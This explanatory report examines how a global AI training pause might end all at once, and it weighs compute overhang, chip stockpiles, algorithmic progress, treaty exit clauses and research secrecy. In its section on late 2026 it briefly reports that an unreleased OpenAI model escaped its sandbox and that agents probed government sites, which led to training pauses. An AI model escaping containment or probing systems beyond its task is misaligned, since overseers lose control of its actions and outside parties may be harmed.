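# Ending a global AI training pause everywhere at once: race and compute-overhang risks

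## What would it mean for a global AI pause to end everywhere at once?

A global AI pause is an international agreement that stops or caps the training of AI systems above a stated level. No such agreement is in force, but several groups have drafted one, and most of the drafts assume that the pause will eventually end. The simplest ending is a simultaneous restart, in which the limits lift for all parties on the same date. This is easy to write into a treaty and, in principle, gives nobody a head start. But every developer in the world may then begin its largest training run ever on the same day, using whatever chips and methods have accumulated during the pause, and the fear is that this would set off a race.

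Nobody has tried ending a global AI pause everywhere at once. The limited evidence on how a pause might end comes from draft agreements, the texts of older treaties, and a few short stoppages by single companies.

### What a pause would stop

An AI model like the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude is an enormous list of numbers, called weights. Training is the automated process that sets them. The model predicts a piece of text or attempts a task, and a program measures the error and adjusts the weights to make the next attempt slightly better. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given moment, and training one takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Using the finished model to answer questions is a separate activity called inference, which does not change the weights.

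A model's capability depends on its data, its training method and its compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train it. Of these, inspectors can count only compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base their draft treaty on this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, could plausibly lead to human extinction. AI chips are expensive and specialised, they come from a concentrated supply chain, and a frontier training run needs thousands of them. A secret run is therefore hard to equip and power without someone noticing.

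A training threshold limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in a training run. The MIRI draft bans runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would cover even models that are now well behind the frontier. The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

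The parties to such a treaty care about capability, which a cap on compute limits only indirectly. Better data and algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a cap alone slows AI development without pausing it, as Finke (2026) notes at the outset of *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. The MIRI draft would therefore also place legal limits on research into AI algorithms, with inspectors using interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. Enforcing these limits looks much harder than counting chips. How well they worked would matter when the pause ended, because both know-how and hardware can accumulate during a pause.

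During a pause in this sense, people could still use existing models. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would determine whether chips are running an old model or training a new one. The draft restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification, which still allows the safety research that the halt is meant to provide time for. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest another way to pause in *How to pace the US frontier*. A government could stop progress for a while by requiring AI companies to use all their compute to run models for customers, leaving none for training. They think the United States could order this today with little setup, and they treat it as a stopgap until rules exist under which training can resume.

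The pause has to be global because developers outside a partial one would soon catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They expect the next closest developer to take perhaps a couple of years if the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere.

### Compute overhang

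People use the term "compute overhang", or "hardware overhang", loosely. In an older sense, it means that the world already has enough chips to run some far more powerful AI and lacks only the software. In debates about a pause, it usually means how much developers could quickly scale up training once allowed, because compute grew while training was limited. This narrower sense is the one that matters for a restart.

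Invented round numbers can illustrate the worry. Suppose a treaty caps training for some years, while the stock of AI chips grows tenfold and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a tenth. When the cap lifts, a developer can immediately start a run worth a hundred times the largest one from before the pause. Without the treaty, the same increase would have come in smaller steps, with time between them to examine what each new model could do.

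Strictly speaking, only the first factor of ten is compute overhang. The second is algorithmic progress, and a treaty that restricts research might prevent some of it. The first factor is uncertain too, since chip makers may build less when their best customers aren't allowed to train. So two treaties with the same expiry date could lead to jumps of very different sizes, depending on how each affects the chip industry and research during the pause.

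### The ways a pause could end

A treaty can have a fixed expiry date. START, the 1991 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their long-range nuclear forces, had a term of 15 years. An AI pause with a fixed term would end for everyone at once, on a date they would know years in advance.

A pause can instead last until some condition is met. In the MIRI draft, the halt holds until developers can build superintelligence safely. Finke considers other conditions: a council of experts agrees that the risk has fallen far enough, AI systems already in use stop causing serious incidents, or governments set up one joint project to develop advanced AI. A condition that applies to the treaty as a whole also frees all parties together, but nobody can know the date in advance. The joint project is an exception, because Finke assumes that only the project itself would get looser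 limits and everyone outside it would stay under the old ones.

The third route is withdrawal, in which one party gives notice, waits out the notice period and leaves. Formally this frees only that party, though with a technology like AI its rivals would have little reason to stay bound for long. Some treaties explicitly free everyone. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and guns of warships, notice from a single signatory ended the agreement for all of them. If a pause had a similar clause, any one member could end it for everyone at once by giving notice.

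A pause can also end by collapse, in which the agreement stays in force but parties stop obeying it. In 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending its participation in New START before the treaty's fixed term ran out, alleging American violations. Collapse eventually frees every party, but at different times. The first to cheat gains time over the others, who learn of it late or never.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also lets the parties end any treaty at any time if all of them consent. This would free them all at once, on a date they had just chosen.

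A pause can therefore end everywhere at once if it expires, if a treaty-wide condition is met, if all parties agree to end it, or if a party invokes a withdrawal clause like the one in the 1922 naval treaty. A fixed end date gives developers years of warning, which they could spend preparing. A withdrawal clause like the naval treaty's, which required two years' notice, can also give them time to prepare, though less.

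### What older treaties provide

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, looked at how eight earlier cases provide for their own end. The cases cover nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, the climate and the ozone layer.

| Treaty | Built-in duration | Who has used the exit |
|---|---|---|
| START (1991) | 15 years, with a possible 5-year extension | Nobody; later treaties replaced it |
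| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years at least, then until two years after any party's notice | Japan, ending it for all |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first | North Korea in 2003, though many states do not recognise the withdrawal |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | Nobody |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | United States in 2002 |
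| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | No end date | United States, twice |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on ozone (1985, 1987) | No end date | Nobody |

None of the eight treaties contains specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly cover what happens when one state wants to leave before the goal is reached. Several of the arms treaties let a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk.

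Eight cases is a small sample, and some treaties have no need for a test of when to end. A ban on biological weapons doesn't need to define when the weapons become acceptable, because its members want the ban to be permanent. An AI pause is usually a temporary measure for people who want the technology later, so its drafters need such a test and will have to invent one, since these treaties lack it. The only ready-made tools in the table for ending a whole agreement on schedule are the time limits in START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the naval treaty.

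Finke's ratings of the ways to end a pause show why negotiators may well choose a fixed time limit. It rates high on precedent and on verifiability, since anyone can check the date, but low on accuracy, meaning how well the condition tracks whether AI development has become safe. Tying the end to progress in preparedness (safety research, plus society's ability to absorb the shock) rates high on accuracy, medium on verifiability and low on precedent. These are one author's qualitative judgements, but they suggest that the condition countries could most easily agree on is the weakest indicator of whether it is safe to restart.

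Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a cap on training compute, and that none of them can switch off another's chips. Finke recommends that the agreement run for five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. A single country could leave on four months' notice, citing extraordinary events.

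Finke bases the four months on how long data centres take to build. He imagines a country outside the treaty that has just bought enough chips to rival the signatories and is starting on a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, so the signatories should have time to stay ahead. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if there were no such outsider.

Finke prefers to loosen the pause gradually, raising the cap in steps as conditions are met. But if the parties reject the conditions the organisation proposes and cannot agree on an extension, the agreement lapses for everybody on the same day. A simultaneous restart is therefore the plan's default, and it would happen when the parties have failed to agree on what safety requires.

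### Where things stand in late 2026

Many of the people who build frontier models asked in 2026 for the means to slow down, which is a smaller request than a pause. In June, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argued that one lab stopping alone would mainly change who leads the field. The company thought a credible slowdown would need several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped (Quartz, 2026).

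In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace, but does not ask anyone to stop now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described it as a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Their number later reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

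OpenAI has voluntarily paused frontier training twice. In August, it paused training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, also cites early signs that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's risk framework. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counts the September pause as the second in three months. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). ChatGPT and the company's public API kept running throughout, according to the Beijing newspaper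 北京商报 (2026, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*).

After an 11-day pause, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026) and now barred internet access during training (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). This is a very small working example of a pause that ends when a condition is met. A single company set the condition and judged whether it had met it, no treaty bound its rivals, and 11 days is far too short for chips or ideas to build up. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also told staff that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other labs, but notes that getting competitors to agree could be hard.

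Anthropic's leadership supports slowing AI development but opposes stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two, well spent, could greatly reduce the risk. In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are large and that safe development is possible. Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

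That delay lasted six weeks and covered pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, while other research went on. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a model of AI progress to estimate that it pushed back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, but suspects the true figure is slightly higher. If the estimate is roughly right, halting large training runs while research continues does little to delay those capabilities, at least when the halt lasts only a few weeks. Lifland wants to pause all AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If China proved determined to race regardless, Lifland would have American companies resume, but only as fast as they needed to avoid losing.

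Governments are far from doing this. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in a footnote, but they have not agreed to stop or cap anyone's training.

### Two proposals for a long halt

Two documents describe a long halt in enough detail to make their endings worth comparing. One is the November 2025 MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, in which the United States and China lead a coalition that keeps AI training worldwide below the thresholds until superintelligence can be built safely. The two countries are the first members of the Executive Council that governs the coalition. Scher and colleagues say the halt could last decades, and they set no end date.

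The other is *AI 2040*, a scenario from AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of an AI race that goes badly. The course it recommends is called Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) covered the scenario's release on 9 July 2026 and described its core as a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. The two countries strike their deal in 2029. They hold AI at about the level of top human experts from 2030 to 2035, pause entirely in 2035, then restart in 2040 and go on to superintelligence. Without the deal, AI Futures Project would expect superintelligence in 2030 in this scenario. It offers the scenario, including these dates, as a recommendation and says it does not expect events to go this way.

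Lifland and colleagues call the MIRI approach "Plan S". Critics of an indefinite halt say that it will eventually break down, and that the race would then resume at full speed from wherever it stopped. Plan A is meant to avoid that by scaling up slowly and openly. But because it makes all AI research public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, and a restart in 2040 would begin with far more developers at the frontier than there are today.

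## How much computing power and know-how would pile up during the pause?

Chips and know-how can both accumulate while a treaty restricts training. If both followed recent trends through a five-year pause, the world would end it with about 100 times as much AI computing power, and AI methods would need 240 to 7,800 times less computing power for the same result. This might happen if the pause restricted only large training runs, and building and research continued as before. If chip sales stopped growing, computing power would increase only about sixfold, and a treaty that capped chip production could keep the increase even smaller. These figures are extrapolated from measured trends or come from simple models, because there has been no such pause to observe.

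### More chips, better chips and saved money

Analysts measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would perform as many operations per second. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and they needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, roughly twice what New York City uses.

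Since 2024, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, according to the research group Epoch AI. Emberson reported an earlier Epoch estimate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. The newer figure leaves out a surge in 2023. When sales grow this fast, the total stock grows at about the same rate, because older chips soon become a small part of it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips never wore out.

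People often illustrate the overhang with a doubling every six months, which is faster than either measured trend. The gap between the assumptions is small at first and very large after five years:

| Growth in chip sales | Stock after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 6 months (illustration) | 4 times | 16 times | 1,024 times |
| Doubling every 7 months (Emberson) | 3.3 times | 11 times | about 390 times |
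| Doubling every 9 months (Epoch AI) | 2.5 times | 6 times | about 100 times |
| No growth, sales stay at today's level | 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 5.6 times |

The growth has two physical sources, more chips and better ones. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 65% more chips than in the previous quarter and that their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, so the average chip was about 1.2 times as powerful. These figures cover one supplier in a quarter when its customers were switching to a more powerful model, so the split will differ elsewhere. A treaty needs separate rules for the two sources because inspectors can count chips as they leave a factory, but the improvements in each chip come from design work.

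The third source is money, because a developer that cannot train keeps what it would have spent and can put it into a larger run later. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures in Fortune that October. Tom's Hardware put their 2025 total at about $410 billion. Rising budgets have long driven the size of training runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) reports that the compute behind the top models grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years, or about 4.5-fold a year, which better chips alone could not have delivered.

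Developers could use the money they saved during the pause for training only if someone sold or rented them chips. If they all tried to spend it in the same month, prices would rise first, because factories cannot suddenly make several years' worth of chips.

Developers could also enlarge their training runs by reassigning chips they already have. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, running at a realistic but optimistic efficiency, would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, a million H100-equivalents could perform nearly 10²⁸ operations in three months if their owner managed to link them all, which is almost a hundred times the 10²⁶ threshold. Developers use the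 rest of their chips for research and for running models for customers, the two other uses listed in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They therefore have a good deal of room for larger runs before a pause begins, and the chips that accumulate during the pause would add to it.

### Would chip makers keep building?

The last row of the table shows how much the result depends on sales continuing to grow. If the installed stock is doubling every nine months, a year of sales at today's pace adds about nine-tenths of what is already installed. If buyers kept ordering at that pace for five years and no chips wore out, the stock would be 5.6 times as large as it is now. If orders fell by half on the first day of the pause and stayed there, it would still be 3.3 times as large. For the stock to grow a hundredfold, the industry would have to keep expanding each year as fast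 as it has in the boom, while its best customers were barred from the training for which they wanted the largest clusters.

*"Against 'argument from overhang risk'"* (2024), a LessWrong forum post, argues that a pause would slow the build-up of computing power and know-how. It names three inputs to progress at the frontier: hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, which includes software tools and skilled teams. Demand from AI developers drives all three. A pause would weaken that demand, so chip makers would spend less on research and factories, investors would fund fewer projects, and fewer people would enter the field. Many of the steps also have to happen in sequence, so after the pause developers would have to work through parts of the supposed overhang at nearly the speed they would have managed without a pause. As evidence, the post cites the chip shortage of 2023, when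 manufacturers were cautious about expanding even in the middle of a boom. They would probably be more cautious after losing their largest customers.

The first commenter to reply drew the opposite conclusion and estimated how much larger training runs could become. If each new generation of Nvidia's gaming cards runs AI models four times better than the last, and three generations appear during a three-year pause, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute. Algorithms improve at least as fast, which brings the factor to 4,096. If developers also doubled their budgets every year, the first run after the pause would effectively be about 32,000 times larger than the last one before it.

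The estimate of a 64-fold hardware gain in three years is too high. It would require better chips alone to increase computing power fourfold a year, which is faster than Epoch's estimates for better chips and more chips combined. If the total stock of computing power kept doubling every nine months, it would grow about 16-fold in three years, including any chips bought with the extra spending.

The commenter's other points are stronger. A shortage can come from physical limits on how fast factories can be built, or from Nvidia's near-monopoly, since a monopolist makes more money by producing less. Neither would show that manufacturers cut back when demand weakens. Nvidia also had customers long before frontier training existed, and demand for running existing models would keep rising during a pause. Another commenter thought that existing commitments would delay any fall in hardware research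 for a few years, and that a pause would deter people from joining the field only if it lasted at least five years and everyone expected it to continue.

Figures on who uses the chips partly support the second side. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, so most were elsewhere. But Google and Meta, which also train frontier models, hold a large part of the rest, so the figures do not show how much demand would remain under a ban on training.

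Running models for customers could plausibly keep chip sales near their current level, but it is less likely to keep them growing 2.5-fold a year. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes a loop in which more capable models bring in more revenue, which attracts investment and pays for the next round of spending. Under a pause the models would stay the same, and sales of a product that no longer improves usually level off once most people who want it have it. Frontier models were still far from that point in 2026, since many firms had only begun to use them. During a five-year pause that restricted only training, the stock of computing power would likely grow to between 6 and 100 times its original size, probably in the lower part of that range, though nobody has the data to narrow the estimate further.

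A known end date would also affect when developers buy chips. AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, so a developer preparing for a training run in five years has little reason to stockpile today's chips and would do better to order the newest ones for delivery shortly before the restart. The chip stock could then look harmless for most of the pause and climb steeply near the end, limited only by factory output. An inspector who wanted early warning would have to monitor factory capacity as well as chips.

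### How the MIRI draft would limit the chips

The MIRI draft has rules for both physical sources of growth, more chips and better chips. Article VI lets the treaty's Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, to stop countries from building up a capacity for sudden breakout. The limit should leave room for replacing ageing chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications". If that expansion were 10% a year, the stock of chips would be 1.6 times as large after five years. Article VIII restricts research into more advanced ways to manufacture AI chips and into faster or more efficient designs.

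Other rules track the stock of chips. Within 120 days, each country must gather every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites and submit a register of them. It must then update the register at least every 90 days. Countries must give 14 days' notice and get approval from the treaty's technical body before moving chips. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. Monitoring of new chips starts when they are made, and any factory that inspectors cannot monitor must stop production.

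The concentrated supply chain makes this feasible. Scher and colleagues report that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, that two or three firms dominate the market for the fast memory AI chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines. The draft treats chip-making equipment more strictly than chips because a factory can keep producing chips for many years. Chip sales within the coalition have a presumption of approval, but equipment sales require the agreement of every Executive Council member.

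However, the United States or China could block the production limit, because the draft says that the Executive Council "may" impose one, and the council's proactive decisions need consensus. If they never agreed on a number, monitored factories could keep making chips, and the stock would grow even under full inspection. The chip and research rules also don't address saved money.

Scher and colleagues considered a stricter treaty that would ban all production of AI chips, or decommission the existing chips together with the industry that makes them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of running existing models, and because they think inspectors can monitor chips well enough. A restart under their draft would therefore begin with at least today's chips. Once the cap of 10²⁴ operations was lifted, developers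 could resume training runs of 10²⁶ or more within weeks, even if the stock of chips hadn't grown. That would only bring them back to a scale they had reached before the pause. Any growth beyond it would come from new chips, the reserve they already had, or better methods.

### How fast methods improve

If training a model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations last year and better methods can train an equally good one with 10²⁵ this year, algorithmic progress was threefold. The improvements can come from the model's internal design, the training procedure or the choice of data.

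Estimates of the usual rate of algorithmic progress differ widely. Scher and colleagues use threefold a year, from Ho and colleagues (2024). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates about sixfold. Over five years, these rates compound to 243-fold and 7,776-fold. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) reports industry rumours of tenfold a year, which would compound to 100,000-fold. Even the lowest of these totals exceeds the hundredfold growth in chips at the current trend.

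Progress can also come in large jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7, equal to roughly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. A discovery of that size could come during a pause with little warning.

Anthropic's disclosures from December 2026 suggest that methods now matter more than the size of a training run. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, states that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, but still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for research. Some Anthropic models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic is describing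 its own models and believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the relative importance of methods and compute may be different at other companies.

Part of the gain comes after pretraining, from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards good results. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, yet their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140. A pause that only forbade new pretraining would still allow reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns that limits on pretraining alone could push developers to do more of it. To address this, the MIRI draft sets a separate cap of 10²³ operations on further training of any model that already existed when the agreement took effect. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above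 the draft's main threshold. Many are free to download, so the treaty could not take them back and could only make large modifications illegal.

Past averages may also be out of date. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Other measures of capability did not speed up as much, and researchers disagree about why. Loss can fall because of larger runs as well as better methods, so the acceleration cannot simply replace the sixfold estimate. But it does make forecasts based on the slower years look less reliable.

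At these rates, know-how would undermine a compute cap long before the pause ended. To match a 10²⁶-operation model with a 10²⁴-operation run, developers need methods a hundred times as efficient. Getting there takes about two and a half years at the sixfold rate and a little over four at the threefold rate. After that, a run within the cap could produce a model as capable as many 2026 frontier models. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls the Anthropic figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough. One commenter replied that Anthropic spoke of "most" of its models, so its strongest ones may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

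Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel lower the compute cap whenever a model reaches a given test score with less compute than its predecessors needed. That would keep the pause effective, but it would also widen the gap between the largest legal training run and the largest run the chips could support when the limits lifted.

### Research without large runs

All these rates come from years when developers were training ever larger models. A pause would stop that growth, and there are good reasons to expect methods to improve more slowly without it.

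Researchers need compute to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If a pause cut research compute to a tenth and the same people stayed at work, progress would continue at about 35% of its former speed. Over five years, the sixfold yearly trend would then produce a 24-fold gain instead of a 7,776-fold gain, and the threefold trend would produce a sevenfold gain.

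The main reason for doubt is that labour in the formula includes AI systems that do research, and existing models keep running during a pause. If research labour rose tenfold while compute fell to a tenth, the formula gives progress about 1.3 times as fast as before. It probably overstates the value of extra labour in such an extreme case, since researchers cannot test their ideas without compute, as Tadepalli notes. This is an argument for restricting research compute as well as the size of the final training run.

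Some methods also yield large savings only at large scale. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text, might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in one of 10²⁵. During a pause, researchers confined to small runs would see only the factor of 1.1 and might well drop the idea. If they kept it, they would see its full benefit only after the restart, when they could use it at the larger scale. Measurements taken during the pause would then understate the accumulated know-how.

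The size of this effect depends on how fast training runs normally grow. In one of Davidson's examples, again with invented numbers, a company triples its training compute in a year and measures an efficiency gain of about 3.3-fold. Holding compute at the earlier level reduces the gain to 2.5-fold. Davidson concludes that the correction is probably small for companies that measure their progress every few months. It could be much bigger for a five-year freeze followed by a large jump in compute.

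Davidson asks whether AI systems could speed up AI research so much that progress feeds on itself without additional chips. Many models of this depend on one number, *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the inputs to research. If *r* is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and if it is below 1, progress peters out. A pause that froze the chip supply but allowed automated research would come close to Davidson's scenario. But the cap would prevent the AI systems from applying their discoveries to large new models, so each round of improvement would have to work within a small one.

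AI Impacts doubts that the staff who used to run large training jobs could make up the loss by moving to work on algorithms. Their skills would not transfer that easily, money was not what held algorithmic research back, and companies already had every reason to pursue it at full speed. A pause might leave algorithmic progress slower or roughly as fast as before, but it is hard to see why human researchers would make it faster.

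### Banning the research itself

Scher and colleagues expect that, without limits on research, consumer computers would eventually be enough to train dangerous models. Article VIII of their draft treaty restricts work that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically cut the compute needed to train it. It also covers methods for training across scattered clusters, which would make secret runs easier. A treaty body sorts the restricted work into "controlled" research, which may proceed under monitoring, and "prohibited" research, which countries may not fund, teach, publish or host. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal.

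Enforcement under the draft relies mainly on the fact that few people can do the forbidden research. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies and think only hundreds of them are critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in organisations whose projects seem close to what is banned. The draft also limits training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations to techniques on an approved list. Inspectors from both countries must read the code and approve it on site before training starts, and a new method in the code would be evidence of forbidden research.

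There is no such check below 10²² operations. Sixteen H100s can perform that many in about a week, so anyone with $500,000 of hardware could run one small experiment after another without reporting any. They would learn less from these than from large runs, for the reasons Davidson gives, but some ideas work at every scale.

The draft's assumptions about existing models are outdated. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that the models of the time were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence much just by running. They added that it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing forbidden research. Tadepalli reports that by October 2026, METR had concluded that Anthropic's research had sped up over the previous year and had attributed 80% of the increase to AI. Tadepalli thinks the true share is below half,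 because Anthropic also expanded its research compute. On either estimate, a pause that began in 2027 would leave companies with models that can do a meaningful part of AI research, and inspectors would have to check what those models were working on. Scher and colleagues wrote that a treaty would need controls on running models, as well as on training them, once AI could substantially automate AI development.

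Nobody has estimated how much research would slip through such a ban. Even a tenth of the sixfold trend would add up to a gain of about 2.4-fold over five years, but the full trend implies a gain in the thousands. The research ban could therefore affect the size of the overhang more than any of the rules on chips.

### Gains that developers keep to themselves

When researchers publish a better method, everyone can use it, and the treaty's officials can lower the training threshold in response. The officials won't learn of a method that a company keeps secret until the company uses it in a training run, which might be the first one after the restart.

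AI companies already keep much secret. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusually close access to its internal evidence, then redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative because the details might help rivals move faster. Companies usually hide even how many operations went into a model. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that revealing the company's figures had a competitive downside, according to IT之家.

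A known restart date would give companies more reason to keep discoveries secret. A company that published a discovery during the pause would let every rival use it in the first large training run, while keeping it secret could give the company a head start. The MIRI draft treaty would add to the secrecy because it forbids publishing prohibited research, so any progress the ban failed to prevent would mostly be hidden. The draft does require governments to set up secure channels through which researchers can legally report accidental discoveries to the treaty's research division. That division might end up with the world's best collection of unused AI methods, which it would have to protect from theft for as long as the pause lasted.

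Some preparation would hardly look like research. Running existing models for customers generates conversations and records of completed work that can help train the next model, and AI Impacts lists such data among the ways AI progress feeds further progress. The MIRI draft requires developers to show inspectors their data before any training run above 10²² operations. This rule would not trigger an inspection of data that a company was saving for a run after the restart, because no run would have used it yet.

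Training environments raise a similar difficulty. These are simulated workplaces or automatically graded problem sets in which a model practises during reinforcement learning. Programmers can build them with ordinary computers, and a pause of several years would leave time to build many. An environment built to test whether an existing model can safely manage a company's accounts could later teach a stronger model to do the same job, so an inspector could not easily tell safety testing from preparation for later training.

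Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a partial remedy. The company has started publishing how much of its AI research is done by AI and how it divides its compute, and it plans to let outside evaluators verify the numbers. Such figures could show treaty members that a company was still doing frontier research, even if it kept its methods confidential.

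Finally, a team can spend the pause planning its first large run, down to the number of chips, the order of the data and the settings of the training program. Such plans need no special hardware, and an inspector is unlikely to find them. But they are the least dependable part of the stock, because developers learn from each run how to do the next. AI Impacts expects a run of 10²⁸ operations to go better for a team that did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, though it does not know by how much. After five years without large runs, no team would have that recent experience.

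## How sharply could capabilities rise after the restart?

After a two-year pause, AI progress might resume at its old rate, leaving every later model two years behind schedule, or developers might immediately reach the level they would have reached without the pause. AI Impacts described both possibilities in 2023 and put the truth "somewhere in the middle", but did not know where.

Capabilities would probably rise faster after a long pause than before it if chips had piled up in the meantime, because a developer with ten times as many chips can run far more experiments.

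Capabilities are unlikely to leap all the way to where they would have been without the pause, because developers would have gained better methods, data and experience in those years as well as more chips. AI Impacts suggests imagining that somebody in 2018 had trained a model with as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and asking how much weaker than GPT-4 it would have been. If it would have been only slightly weaker, compute drives almost all progress, and more chips can make up for nearly all of the lost time. If it would have been much weaker, developers can catch up only as far as their methods, data and experience have improved during the pause.

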